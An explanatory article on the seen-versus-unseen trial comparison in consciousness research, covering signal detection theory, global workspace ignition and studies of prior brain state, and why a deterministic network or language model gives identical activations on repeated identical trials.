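# Testing deterministic networks with the seen-versus-unseen trial comparison

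## What the seen-versus-unseen comparison is and why a deterministic network lacks it

The seen-versus-unseen comparison is a standard method in consciousness research. Researchers present the same weak stimulus many times, sort the presentations by whether the participant reported noticing it, and compare brain activity between the two groups. Some researchers now want to apply such tests to artificial neural networks, but a deterministic network responds identically each time it receives the same input, so its trials can't be sorted into seen and unseen.

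Suppose an experimenter plays the same faint tone to a person in 100 trials, and the person reports hearing it in about 50 of them. The experimenter can then compare what the brain did when the person noticed the tone with what it did when they missed it. If a deterministic network trained to detect tones receives the same recording 100 times after its training has stopped, every run produces the same internal values and the same output. The experimenter can't make the comparison because the network either detects the tone in all 100 trials or misses it in all of them.

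The human half of this example comes from a real experiment. Eklund, Gerdfeldter and Wiens (2019), in *Effects of a Manual Response Requirement on Early and Late Correlates*, tested 52 listeners with a 1,000 Hz tone lasting a tenth of a second. They first estimated the loudness at which each listener heard about half of the tones, lowering the level after every "heard" response and raising it after every "not heard". A tone at that level is a near-threshold stimulus, which is weak enough that a person notices it on some presentations and misses it on others. The main session mixed 480 of these tones with 60 tones that were 10 decibels louder and 60 trials with no tone. Listeners reported hearing 43 to 46% of the near-threshold tones and 97 to 98% of the louder ones. They also reported a tone on 6 to 9% of the silent trials.

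### Why the stimulus stays the same

If the seen and unseen trials share one stimulus, a difference between the average brain responses cannot come from the stimulus. Comparing loud tones with faint ones would not rule out this cause, because the ear and the auditory cortex respond more strongly to a louder sound whether or not anyone notices it. Eklund and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalp and subtracted the average response to unheard tones from the average response to heard ones. The difference showed a negative deflection around 200 milliseconds after the tone and a positive one around 400. In vision, *Towards a bridge between intracerebral and surface EEG signatures of conscious report* describes a similar late positive difference, between 350 and 500 milliseconds, when comparing responses to faint targets that patients saw with responses to those they did not.

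Researchers call this the contrastive method, and many early versions of it did not hold the display constant. They used masking, in which a second image follows so soon after the first that it can keep the viewer from seeing the first. Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007), in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, flashed a digit for 16 milliseconds and surrounded its position with letters after a delay of 16 to 100 milliseconds. Participants mostly missed the digit at the shortest delays and nearly always saw it at the longest. But the letters evoke their own brain response, which overlaps the response to the digit at a different point for each delay. Del Cul and colleagues subtracted the response to the letters alone, but two components tied to the letters remained because their size changed with the delay. The team therefore also compared seen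 and unseen digits at a single delay of 50 milliseconds.

Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of recordings made inside the human skull, treat this as a general weakness of masking studies. If the mask comes earlier or stays longer in the unseen condition, the timing may explain a difference in brain activity. The field has since moved towards designs with identical stimulation in both conditions. These designs can use a faint stimulus, but they don't have to. Gutschalk, Micheyl and Oxenham (2008), in *Neural Correlates of Auditory Perceptual Awareness under Informational Masking*, hid a regularly repeating tone among randomly varying ones, and their listeners heard it on only about half of the presentations.

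Keeping the stimulus constant rules out stimulus differences as an explanation for differences between seen and unseen trials, but other explanations remain. Stockart and colleagues point out that attention, arousal and expectation may already differ before the stimulus arrives, and that the brain has to plan and carry out a report afterwards. Eklund and colleagues partly addressed the reporting problem by having listeners press a key if they heard the tone in some blocks and if they did not hear it in others. Both deflections appeared under either instruction, though the planned analysis was inconclusive about whether pressing the key changed their size.

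### Access, felt experience and the workspace

"Noticing" a tone can mean two things, and the usual form of the distinction comes from Block's (1995) *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*. Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience, or what it is like to hear the tone. Access is the availability of information for report, reasoning and control of action. Block's example of experience without access is a person deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been roaring outside for some time. On Block's account, the person experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon.

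Access also requires more than an effect on behaviour. Some patients with damage to the visual cortex say that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess correctly whether a line shown there is vertical or horizontal. The information affects the guess, but the patient cannot reason from it or act on it unprompted, so Block does not count it as accessed. Similarly, a right answer from a machine is weak evidence of access on its own. A missing report does not prove that access was missing either. Block calls reportability the best practical guide to access but denies that access requires it, since chimpanzees presumably have some access. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* (2018) adds that a state may be accessible without anyone reporting it. The seen-versus-unseen comparison sorts trials by report, so it bears on access but cannot settle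 whether a network has felt experience.

The best-known theory of access, global workspace theory, holds that many specialised processes run in parallel in the brain, and that information is accessed when it enters a limited shared channel, the workspace, which broadcasts it to the rest. Del Cul and colleagues describe the supposed mechanism. Activity that passes a threshold feeds back on itself through loops between distant brain areas and grows into a lasting, widespread pattern called ignition, while weaker activity dies away. The theory therefore predicts two-state responses near the threshold, meaning that brain responses across many trials with the same stimulus should fall into two clusters. A graded response would instead vary along a single continuum.

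Studies disagree on whether brain responses to faint sounds fall into two clusters or form a continuum. Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021), in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, played faint vowels in noise to 20 people and found that, from about 250 to 300 milliseconds, the same vowel evoked sustained activity on some trials and none on others. Doll, Dykstra and Gutschalk (2024), in *Perceptual awareness of near-threshold tones scales gradually with auditory cortex activity*, had listeners rate faint tones on a six-point scale and found that the responses shrank step by step with the ratings. The first team measured a pattern across the whole scalp and the second measured auditory cortex activity and pupil size, so both may be right about what they measured. A deterministic network gives only one response to a given stimulus, so repeated trials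 produce no spread of responses that could form either two clusters or a continuum.

### Evidence, noise and the criterion

Signal detection theory expresses the same point quantitatively. It assumes that on each trial the observer has some amount of internal evidence that a stimulus is present. This amount varies from trial to trial, and the variation is called noise. The observer reports a stimulus whenever the evidence exceeds a fixed level, called the criterion. Reporting a stimulus that is present is a hit, failing to report it is a miss, and reporting one that is absent is a false alarm. Experiments include catch trials, which contain no stimulus, to measure false alarms. Without these trials, an observer who always answered "yes" would have a perfect score.

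In the simplest version the evidence follows a bell curve, centred higher when a stimulus is present. Let H be the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate, and z the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

- sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), is the distance between the two curves;
- the criterion, c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)], is the observer's caution, measured from the midpoint between them.

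In the blocks where Eklund and colleagues' listeners pressed a key for a heard tone, H averaged 43.1% and F 6.4%. That gives a d′ of roughly 1.35 and a c of roughly 0.85: the tones were moderately detectable, and the listeners were reluctant to say so. (Values computed from group averages are only approximate.)

Sensitivity and the criterion can change independently. Doll and colleagues ran one experiment in which listeners pressed a button when they heard a tone and another in which they used the rating scale. Among listeners who received tones at the same level relative to the noise, the hit rate was 32% in the first experiment and 55% in the second. Sensitivity barely differed (1.2 against 1.4, not a significant change), while the criterion fell from 1.14 to 0.56. Many of the extra "heard" trials would therefore have counted as misses under the stricter criterion, with much the same evidence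 behind them. An unseen trial is thus one on which the evidence fell below the observer's criterion, and the stimulus may still have produced a response in the brain. Missed tones in the first experiment did evoke a small response in auditory cortex.

If a stimulus produces average evidence s, the criterion is k, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the observer reports the stimulus with probability Φ((s − k)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability rises with stimulus strength and equals one half where s = k. The rise gets steeper as σ shrinks. At σ = 0 it becomes a step, so the observer reports every presentation of a stimulus above the criterion and none of a stimulus below it. However finely the experimenter adjusts the strength, there is no level at which the observer reports half of the presentations.

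### What a trained network repeats exactly

A trained network is a zero-noise observer of this kind, at least up to its last step. An artificial neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are useful, and then they usually stay fixed. The calculation runs in stages called layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, and passes the results on. These intermediate results are called activations, and they are the closest thing a network has to recorded brain activity. One computation through all the layers, from the input to the output scores, is called a forward pass.

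A language model takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a score for every token that might come next. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, describes the final step. The model rescales the activations of the last layer and multiplies them by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a score called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by dividing e raised to each token's logit by the sum of e raised to every token's logit. If "yes" has a logit of 1.2, "no" has a logit of 1.0, and everything else scores far lower, the probabilities are about 55% and 45%. The program running the model then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called token sampling.

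A "deterministic network" here is any network whose internal activity is fully fixed by its weights, its input and its starting state. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (van Rooyen, 2026), which examines what happens when a two-state test built for brains is applied to a language model, states that a frozen model is a deterministic function of its input and has no trial-to-trial variability of its own. Given the same input, its activations, logits and probabilities repeat exactly. Only the sampled token can differ between runs, and even that stays the same if the program always takes the most probable token. *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making* (Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev, 2024) lists determinism among the ways in which the decisions of convolutional networks, a common design for recognising images, differ from those of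 people.

A language model writes one token at a time, and each sampled token joins the input to the next forward pass. Two runs that begin their answers with "yes" and "no" will therefore show different activations from that word onwards, which could mislead an experimenter. This difference is a consequence of the report, because the runs are by then processing different texts. At the last position before the answer, the two runs are identical.

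The other complication is practical: a commercial model may give varying answers to the same question even when the service always picks the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the order depends on how many requests the server is handling together. With the same data and the same batch of requests, the forward pass repeats exactly. An experimenter can therefore remove the variation by running a private copy under fixed conditions, but an experiment that uses a shared service and leaves the variation in will have noise that depends on how busy the server is.

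Suppose someone hides a faint clue in a text, asks a language model 100 times whether the clue is there, and gets 55 answers of "yes" and 45 of "no". The answers split much as a listener's do. But if the experimenter sorts the runs by answer and subtracts one group's average activations just before the answer from the other's, the result is zero at every layer, because the activations are the same in every run. Rewording the clue would produce a difference, but the stimulus would no longer be constant, which the comparison requires. This leaves open what, if anything, could count as a seen and an unseen trial of the same stimulus in such a system.

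## What makes the same stimulus seen or unseen in a brain

An experimenter can keep a stimulus the same from trial to trial, but the brain keeps changing. Neurons are active even without a stimulus, and this spontaneous activity varies from moment to moment. The brain's condition when a stimulus arrives is called its prior state. If a tone or a flash is faint enough, differences in prior state may determine whether a person notices it.

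### A deterministic simulation with hits and misses

Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, showed how this could work in a computer simulation based on workspace theory. Their model has four levels of cortical area, from a sensory area at the bottom to the most remote area at the top. Each level contains two groups of neurons, one for each possible stimulus. Connections run both up and down the levels, and strong activity in one group suppresses the other.

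A stimulus excites the lowest area, which excites the next, and a brief wave of firing travels to the top. If the stimulus is very short, the wave passes and the firing stops. If the stimulus lasts long enough, the upper areas become active enough to send excitation back down. The lower areas then fire again and support the upper areas in turn. This loop, the model's version of ignition, sustains itself for 200 to 300 milliseconds, until fatigue builds up in the neurons and ends it. It appears in the lowest area as a second peak of firing, after the peak caused directly by the stimulus. When Dehaene and Changeux switched off the downward connections, the first peak remained and the second disappeared.

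They then ran 100 trials with an identical stimulus lasting 15 milliseconds, close to the shortest that could cause ignition. The first peak appeared on most trials. The second was sometimes absent and sometimes strong and prolonged, and its firing rates fell into two clusters. Average electrical activity was almost the same on the two kinds of trial until about 110 milliseconds after the stimulus, then diverged sharply.

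Nothing in this version of the model is random. Each neuron's voltage oscillates by itself, and the neurons differ slightly, so their combined activity fluctuates irregularly and looks chaotic. The stimulus arrived at a different point in this activity on each trial. When its first signals reached the lowest area while neurons there were already partly excited, more of them fired and sent more excitation upwards, which made ignition more likely. According to Dehaene and Changeux, anyone who knew the current state and firing history of every neuron could predict the outcome of each trial with certainty. They also tried coarser measurements, which were much less useful. Of the average firing rate, the average voltage, and the size and timing of the oscillations, only the timing predicted ignition, with a p-value just under 0.05.

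Because the simulation was deterministic, Dehaene and Changeux could also replay a stretch of activity exactly. They chose a period in which one group of neurons had ignited without a stimulus, restarted the model from the same initial state, and added a stimulus for the other group at various moments. During the spontaneous ignition, the stimulus produced only the brief upward wave. Before or after the spontaneous ignition, the same stimulus caused full ignition, and when it came just before, it also prevented the spontaneous one. They compare the blocked stimulus to inattentional blindness, in which people absorbed in a mental task fail to notice something conspicuous.

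The model proves that a fully deterministic system can produce both outcomes, seen and unseen, for the same stimulus, as long as the system has activity of its own that carries over from one moment to the next. The model has only two stimuli and a handful of simulated areas, so it cannot establish that brains work this way.

Random noise during the trial can have the same effect. Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues (2022), in *A Connectome-Based Model of Conscious Access in Monkey Cortex*, simulated 40 areas of the macaque cortex, using anatomical measurements of how strongly the areas connect. A weak current injected into the first visual area sometimes led to lasting activity in frontal and parietal areas, starting about 200 milliseconds later, and sometimes to a response that faded. The hits and misses they compared had the same stimulus and model settings, and differed only in the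 random noise. The two simulations therefore don't show how much of the outcome in a real brain is already determined when the stimulus arrives.

### Where a weak signal is lost

Van Vugt, Dagnino and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold for conscious report*, traced faint signals through the brains of monkeys. They recorded neurons firing in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, in V4, a later visual area, and in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain. On half of the trials, a faint circle appeared for 50 milliseconds. After a 450-millisecond delay, the monkeys looked at where the circle had been if they had seen it, or at a separate grey dot if they had not. They made false alarms on about 5 to 10% of the trials without a circle.

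Reported circles evoked more activity than missed circles of the same contrast in all three areas. To find out where the signal was lost, the team calculated activity on missed trials as a percentage of activity on reported trials. For the faintest circles, which the monkeys reported less than 40% of the time, the percentage was 46% in V1 and only 14% in V4. Much of the signal had therefore been lost by V1, and more was lost between V1 and V4. For the clearest circles, which they reported more than 80% of the time, the percentage was 83% in V4 but only 22% in prefrontal cortex. For circles of intermediate contrast, it was 62% in V4 and 33% in prefrontal cortex.

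A miss can thus mean that the signal faded early or that it was lost after passing through the visual areas. Even a strong response in a visual area does not guarantee a report. V4 responded at least as strongly to the clearest circles when the monkeys missed them as to the faintest ones when they reported them. Prefrontal activity differed between hits and misses at every contrast. However, the neurons recorded there help to plan eye movements, and the monkeys answered with their eyes, so part of this difference may reflect the answer.

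Some of the variation could arise in the eye, before the signal reaches the cortex, but at least some must arise inside the brain, because it remains when the eye is bypassed. Van Vugt and colleagues applied five small electrical pulses directly to V1, which makes a monkey see a spot of light. V4 still responded more strongly on reported trials than on missed ones at every level of current. The response on missed trials was 16% of the response on reported trials for the weakest currents and 83% for the strongest.

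### Predicting the report before the stimulus

If prior state matters, measurements from before the stimulus should help predict the report. Van Vugt and colleagues tested several, including pupil size, firing rates, rhythms in the brain's electrical activity, and the time a monkey took to start the trial. They scored each measure by the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen hit above a randomly chosen miss. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. Firing rates before the stimulus scored between 0.50 and 0.52. A combination of all the measures reached 0.58 or 0.59, depending on the area recorded. Firing during the 300 milliseconds after the stimulus scored 0.71 to 0.74.

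The measured prior state therefore predicted the report only weakly. The team suggests that better measurements would improve the prediction and that random variation in neurons may account for part of the remaining uncertainty. The weak prediction alone is not enough to determine how much of that uncertainty is due to later noise. In Dehaene and Changeux's simulation, the prior state determined every outcome, yet coarse measurements still missed nearly all of its influence.

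In people, brain activity well before a stimulus can predict whether they will see it. Baria, Maniscalco and He (2017), in *Initial-state-dependent, robust, transient neural dynamics encode conscious visual perception*, showed 11 people a near-threshold striped patch that tilted left or right. On average, they reported seeing it on 49% of trials. The researchers recorded the brain's magnetic fields with 273 sensors outside the head and kept only fluctuations slower than five cycles per second. They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from examples, to tell seen trials from unseen ones.

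The classifier did better than chance at every moment from one second before the patch appeared, and its accuracy peaked at 80% about 700 milliseconds after the patch. Filtering out fast fluctuations can make later activity appear earlier, so the team repeated the analysis with a short moving average instead, and the prediction still began 900 milliseconds before the patch. Individually, 5 of the 11 participants showed a significant prediction during the second before the patch, 3 were borderline, and 3 showed none.

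The pattern of activity across the sensors before the stimulus predicted whether it would be seen, but the overall strength of the activity did not. A classifier trained on one moment in the second before the stimulus also worked at the other moments, so the predictive pattern was fairly stable. A slow change in attention or alertness could produce such a pattern.

In *Propagation of activity through the cortical hierarchy*, Rowland, van der Plas and colleagues (2023) found another predictor in mice, also by stimulating the cortex directly. In the part of the cortex that processes touch, they made neurons sensitive to light, activated between 5 and 150 of them with a laser, and rewarded the mice for licking a spout in response. In 11 sessions with five mice, the midpoint of the detection curve was about 22 neurons.

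In the half-second before stimulation, activity varied more across neurons before misses than before hits, though average activity did not differ. In 10 of the 11 sessions, the chance of detection fell as this variance rose. Rowland and colleagues interpret the variance as background noise that makes the activity of a few extra neurons harder to detect. On missed trials, a classifier could find traces of the stimulation in the stimulated area for about a second, but none in a neighbouring area that normally receives signals from it.

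The team varied which neurons they activated, and how many, on every trial, so this experiment does not strictly compare identical stimuli. The variance still helped to predict detection after they accounted for the number of neurons. It was also related to how far the session had progressed and how often the mouse had recently received a reward, so some of the effect may reflect changes in motivation.

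### Effects on sensitivity and on the criterion

A prior state can turn a miss into a hit by raising sensitivity or by lowering the criterion, and researchers need catch trials to tell the two apart. Baria and colleagues included only a few catch trials and left them out of their analysis, so the pattern that preceded seen trials could have had either effect.

Half of the trials in the monkey experiment had no stimulus, so van Vugt and colleagues could look for changes in both criterion and sensitivity. They built one combination of measures to predict false alarms, and it scored 0.60 to 0.62. They built another to separate hits from misses with as little effect as possible on false alarms. High values of the false-alarm measure went with higher firing in all three areas before the stimulus. This would leave the neurons closer to the threshold for ignition, so it acts like a lower criterion.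 High values of the other measure went with a stronger response to the stimulus, especially in the higher areas, and this acts like higher sensitivity.

In *Network mechanisms of ongoing brain activity's influence on conscious visual perception*, Wu, Podvalny and colleagues (2024) mapped the two effects across the human brain. They showed 25 people faint pictures of faces, animals, houses and manufactured objects during functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. Scrambled versions of the pictures served as catch trials. Participants reported recognising an object in 48% of the real pictures and 28% of the scrambled ones. The researchers then related these reports to brain activity in the two seconds before each picture.

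Higher activity in visual areas was associated with a stricter criterion, meaning fewer hits and fewer false alarms. Higher activity in the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and in the right anterior insula, a region folded inside the cortex, was associated with a looser criterion. Sensitivity was higher when activity was high in other regions, especially the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and the retrosplenial cortex, towards the back of the brain. But in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, more than half of the locations that predicted sensitivity also predicted the criterion.

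In the visual areas of monkeys, more firing before the stimulus went with more reports that something was there, whereas in those of people, higher activity measured by the scanner went with fewer. These results need not conflict, because blood oxygen and firing rates are different measures, and recognising an object is a different task from detecting a circle. But they don't support a general rule that a more active visual system makes an observer readier to report a stimulus.

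### A test for two states

Since the criterion affects which trials count as seen, Sergent and colleagues designed their main test of two-state responses not to depend on reports. Their 20 listeners heard the vowels in noise at six levels, one of which had no vowel. In the active session, they identified the vowel and rated its audibility on a continuous scale. In the passive session, they heard the same sounds while doing unrelated tasks, such as mental arithmetic or responding to something on a screen. Half of the listeners did the active session first.

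The test relies on the spread of responses across trials. Suppose that a fraction p of the trials at one sound level end in a high state and the rest in a low state. Let D be the difference between the average responses in the two states, and σ the standard deviation within each state. Then

variance across trials = σ² + p(1 − p)D².

The last term is zero when every trial ends in the same state and largest when the trials divide equally between the two states. A two-state response should therefore vary most from trial to trial at sound levels near the threshold. The average response can't distinguish a graded response from a changing mixture of two states, because both can produce the same S-shaped rise as the sound gets louder.

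The team trained a classifier on each person's scalp recordings to tell trials with no vowel from trials with the loudest one, then gave each trial a number for how far it lay towards the "vowel" side. They did this separately for successive moments after the sound, and compared three models of the resulting numbers. In the null model, the sound level has no effect. In the graded model, the numbers form a single cluster whose centre moves with the sound level. In the two-state model, they form two clusters, and louder sounds make the higher one more common.

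The audibility ratings varied most near the threshold in every participant. At these levels they formed two groups, one near zero and one above the middle of the scale. In the brain recordings, the variance at first was flat or rose steadily with sound level, then developed a peak near the threshold from about 200 to 250 milliseconds. The graded model fit the data best until about 250 milliseconds. The two-state model fit best for most of the period from 250 to 700 milliseconds, and the graded model fit best again after that.

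When the team did use the reports, the results were closer to what two states would produce, with all unheard trials resembling silence. If responses were graded, louder sounds should have evoked more activity even on trials that a listener reported as unheard. The model could also predict from a trial's brain activity whether the listener would report hearing the vowel, even though the team had fitted it without any reports.

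The passive session tested whether the split depended on making a decision about the sound. Without the task, a large late positive wave and activity in areas that prepare movement disappeared. Other late activity continued until about 700 milliseconds, and its variance still peaked, although at louder levels than before. Sergent and colleagues also interrupted the session at random to ask what was on the participant's mind. Activity between 250 and 700 milliseconds after the preceding sound predicted whether the participant would say it was the sound. They conclude that the split into two states reflects access itself and does not depend on the task. Seven other people who did only a passive session showed the same late activity, as did five others who heard pure tones instead of vowels.

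### How strong the evidence for two states is

Van Rooyen reanalysed the same recordings in 2026 and obtained a similar result for the active session, but the advantage of the two-state model was small. The advantage is measured in nats. The researcher fits each model to most of the trials and then calculates how probable the model makes the remaining trials. The difference between two models in nats is the natural logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities. One nat is about 1.44 bits, and the result does not depend on the units of the recording.

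Between 435 and 495 milliseconds, where the result was most stable, the two-state model outperformed the graded one by 0.0025 to 0.003 nat per trial. An advantage of 0.003 nat means that the two-state model made a typical held-back trial only 0.3% more probable (e^0.003 ≈ 1.003). It predicted better in 12 to 14 of the 20 participants, depending on the moment. The graded model's advantage over the null model was about thirty times as large as the two-state model's advantage over the graded one. Most of what the models explained was that louder vowels evoke larger responses.

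The original analysis made the two-state model look more dominant because it used a different kind of score. It estimated the probability that the two-state model was the best description for more people in the population than either of its rivals. At the same moments this probability was 0.999, but it fell to between 0.81 and 0.86 when van Rooyen removed the null model and compared only the other two. The starting time was also less certain, because the probability first exceeded 0.95 at 315 milliseconds in one calculation and at 375 milliseconds when every held-back trial counted equally.

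A small advantage does not rule out two distinct states in the brain, because scalp recordings may blur them. In the two-state models fitted to the data, the states were only about 1.2 to 1.5 noise standard deviations apart, and two bell curves that close together merge into a single hump. Van Rooyen also ran a standard test for more than one hump on the real recordings, pooled across participants, and found only one, which is consistent with this merging.

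The passive session gives less support to the two-state account. Sergent and colleagues based their conclusion about that session on the variance, its relation to the active session, and the answers about mind-wandering, and did not report a comparison of all three models. When van Rooyen ran that comparison, the graded model ranked first at every moment from 225 to 645 milliseconds, but its advantage did not survive a correction for testing many moments. The data fit two explanations. Brain responses to the vowel may be graded and split into two states only when a listener has to make a decision about it. Or people who are not attending may need a louder vowel to notice it, so that too few trials in the passive session exceeded their threshold.

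Graded responses can also look like two states if the brain responds earlier on some trials than on others. A measurement at one fixed moment will then catch the response on some trials and miss it on others, which raises the variance even though the response is equally strong each time. The original two-state model can fit this extra variance more easily than the original graded model. Van Rooyen therefore built new versions of both models that let the response vary in timing and size from trial to trial. Each version had to predict the whole course of a trial from 255 to 705 milliseconds, instead of one moment at a time.

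In this comparison the two-state model was ahead by 0.00457 nat per trial (95% interval −0.00025 to 0.00939). The interval includes zero, so the data do not establish that either model is better. The advantage was similar without allowing for variation in timing or size (0.00421, with an interval that again just included zero), so variable timing does not seem to explain it.

Before looking at the real result, van Rooyen tested the method on simulated participants and set criteria for trusting it. The method found two states in 49 of 50 simulated datasets that contained them, and in none generated by the graded models. But it also found two states in 12 of 100 datasets made by reshuffling real recordings, when the criteria allowed only one such result. Nobody knows whether those recordings contain two states, so it is unclear whether the 12 were errors. In another condition, all 50 datasets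 had too few usable participants to give a result. Under the criteria set beforehand, the comparison therefore describes these 20 people and cannot decide between the models. The data do rule out a two-state advantage of 0.0114 nat or more. Van Rooyen had set that limit at a third of the advantage seen in one set of simulated two-state participants.

Prior state adds a complication that neither analysis resolves. If it makes a person more sensitive on some trials than on others, the threshold changes from trial to trial. The same vowel may then be well above the threshold on one trial and well below it on the next, so purely graded responses could appear to fall into two groups. Van Rooyen points out that none of the models allows for this.

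### What a network test would have to imitate

The seen-versus-unseen comparison can work whether or not the brain has separate seen and unseen states. It requires only that responses to the same stimulus differ between trials and that the difference affects the report. Variation added to an artificial network should therefore resemble the brain's variation in source and timing, more than it should produce any particular shape of response.

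In brains the variation is internal, since it remains when electrodes or lasers deliver the stimulus directly to the cortex. Part of it is present before the stimulus, but no one has measured the prior state well enough to say how large that part is. The variation also has structure, and Baria and colleagues found that it can relate to the content of the stimulus. When people had not seen a tilted patch, they still had to guess which way it tilted, and they were more likely to guess left if their brain activity beforehand had resembled the usual response to a left-tilted patch. Adding an independent random number to every unit of a network would not normally create such a resemblance.

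The variation also affects how the brain processes a stimulus before the participant reports anything. In the active session of Sergent and colleagues' experiment, brain responses to the same vowel began to diverge about a quarter of a second after it started, while the answer screen appeared only after two to three seconds.

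## Whether a deterministic network can be tested this way at all

Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop workspace theory, have proposed a form of this test for language models in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). The paper responds to research by the AI company Anthropic on the J-space, a set of internal directions in a language model that correspond to words the model is poised to say. They find that the J-space resembles a workspace in several ways, but write that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". To look for it, they would show a model a picture at increasing levels of contrast. If entry into the workspace is all-or-none, J-space activity should switch on abruptly at some contrast, while activity in earlier layers rises steadily. They think a better test would keep the picture exactly at the threshold and check whether responses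 fall into two clusters "across runs".

An experimenter can vary the contrast for any network that accepts pictures. Keeping the picture constant makes less sense, because identical runs produce identical J-space activity, and a single value cannot form two clusters. Van Rooyen, who adapted the human two-state test for a language model, concludes that all variation between trials has to come from the stimuli. Dehaene and Naccache do not say what should differ between their runs. Someone has to decide this before running the test, and the choice affects what the result would mean.

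### The comparison as two equations

Write h for a system's internal response to a stimulus and r for its report, with r = 1 for seen and r = 0 for unseen. Then

h = f(x, s, n)

r = g(h, m)

Here x is the stimulus, s is the prior state, n is noise that arises while the system processes the stimulus, and m is noise that affects only the report. For a listener, x is the tone, s is the brain activity when the tone arrives, n is random neural activity during the trial, and m includes slips such as pressing the wrong key. For a language model, x is the text or picture, s is whatever earlier text has left in the model's context, n is zero unless an experimenter adds it, and m is the random draw of the next token.

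The seen-versus-unseen comparison holds x constant and subtracts the average h on unseen trials from the average h on seen trials, giving a difference Δ. If x, s, n and m are all fixed, every trial produces the same h and the same r, so either the seen group or the unseen group is empty and Δ is undefined. To get trials in both groups, the experimenter must vary the stimulus, the system's internal condition (through s or n), or the report noise.

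A small example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose h = x + s + n, and the system reports the stimulus when h + m is greater than 1. With x = 0.9 and s, n and m at zero, it never reports the stimulus. Now let one quantity rise by 0.2 on half the trials and fall by 0.2 on the other half.

| What varies | h on seen trials | h on unseen trials | Δ | Where the difference comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
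| Stimulus (x) | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | The stimulus |
| Prior state or internal noise (s or n) | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | The system's own condition |
| Report noise (m) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | No internal difference |

In every row, the system reports the stimulus on half the trials, so someone who saw only the reports could not tell the cases apart. Varying s or n matches the human comparison most closely, because the stimulus stays the same while the internal responses differ. The equations simplify the brain in one respect, because prior state can also shift the criterion, which is part of g, and so change a report without changing h.

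Van Rooyen's conclusion is correct for an unaltered model. But an experimenter who can edit a network's activations or add noise to them can vary s or n.

### Why determinism is not the obstacle

In physics, a system is deterministic if its complete state at one moment fixes everything that happens to it afterwards. Brains and their surroundings might together form such a system. If they do, the comparison in Eklund and colleagues' experiment would have worked just as well. Listeners would still have heard a little under half of the faint tones, because their complete state differed from trial to trial even though the tone stayed the same.

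In Klatzmann and colleagues' simulation of the monkey cortex, random noise made the difference between hits and misses. Programs usually create such noise with a pseudo-random number generator, which turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so an experimenter who records the seed for each trial can replay every hit and miss exactly. The stimulus and the seed together determine the outcome, but the experiment still contains both hits and misses because different seeds give different values of n. Dehaene and Changeux's 2005 simulation produced both without random numbers because its ongoing activity kept changing s.

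Randomness alone is not enough either. If a language model used radioactive decay to choose between "yes" and "no", nobody could predict its answer even in principle, but Δ would still be zero.

The comparison therefore requires something other than the stimulus to vary and to affect the internal response before the report. Brains meet this requirement because they stay active between trials, but a language model that starts each run with an empty context does not meet it. Dehaene and Naccache count this lack of self-driven activity among the key differences between such models and the brain, and describe the models as purely reactive.

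### What the variation is for

Whether a network needs variation between trials depends on the role the researcher gives that variation. It might be a tool for measurement, evidence of a two-state mechanism, or a requirement for access itself.

Comparing seen and unseen trials separates the effects of noticing a stimulus from the effects of the stimulus itself. Neuroscientists depend on this comparison because they cannot copy the state of a brain, change one part and run the same moment again, as researchers can with a network. For example, Anthropic's researchers replaced one concept in the J-space with another and the model's answers changed to match, which Dehaene and Naccache call a dream for neuroscientists. Such an intervention shows that a report depends on a particular internal response, and it needs no natural variation. However, it does not show why the same stimulus would gain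 access on one occasion and fail on another.

Variation matters as evidence of a two-state mechanism because workspace theory predicts two clusters of responses to one stimulus. A difference between seen and unseen trials is not enough to show that there are two clusters. Van Rooyen points out that averages sorted by report can show a sudden, ignition-like step even if the underlying process is graded. Suppose that the evidence on each trial follows a single bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that the criterion for reporting "seen" is at its mean. The seen trials will average about 0.8σ above the criterion and the unseen trials about 0.8σ below it, so the two averages will differ by about 1.6σ even though there is only one cluster.

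The absence of noise helps when measuring a response at different stimulus strengths. A deterministic network has only one response at each strength, so the experimenter can trace the response curve directly, without averaging, which in a brain can hide a mixture of two states. But the curve cannot show whether the same stimulus could lead to either of two outcomes. To test that, the experimenter has to vary s or n.

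Clearly perceptible stimuli count against the strongest claim, that access itself requires variation between trials. Eklund and colleagues' listeners reported nearly all of the louder tones, which is no reason to think they had less access to these than to the faint ones. In the formula for two-state variance, the factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 when half of the trials end in the high state to about 0.02 when 98% do. A system that accessed a stimulus every time would show no variation of this kind.

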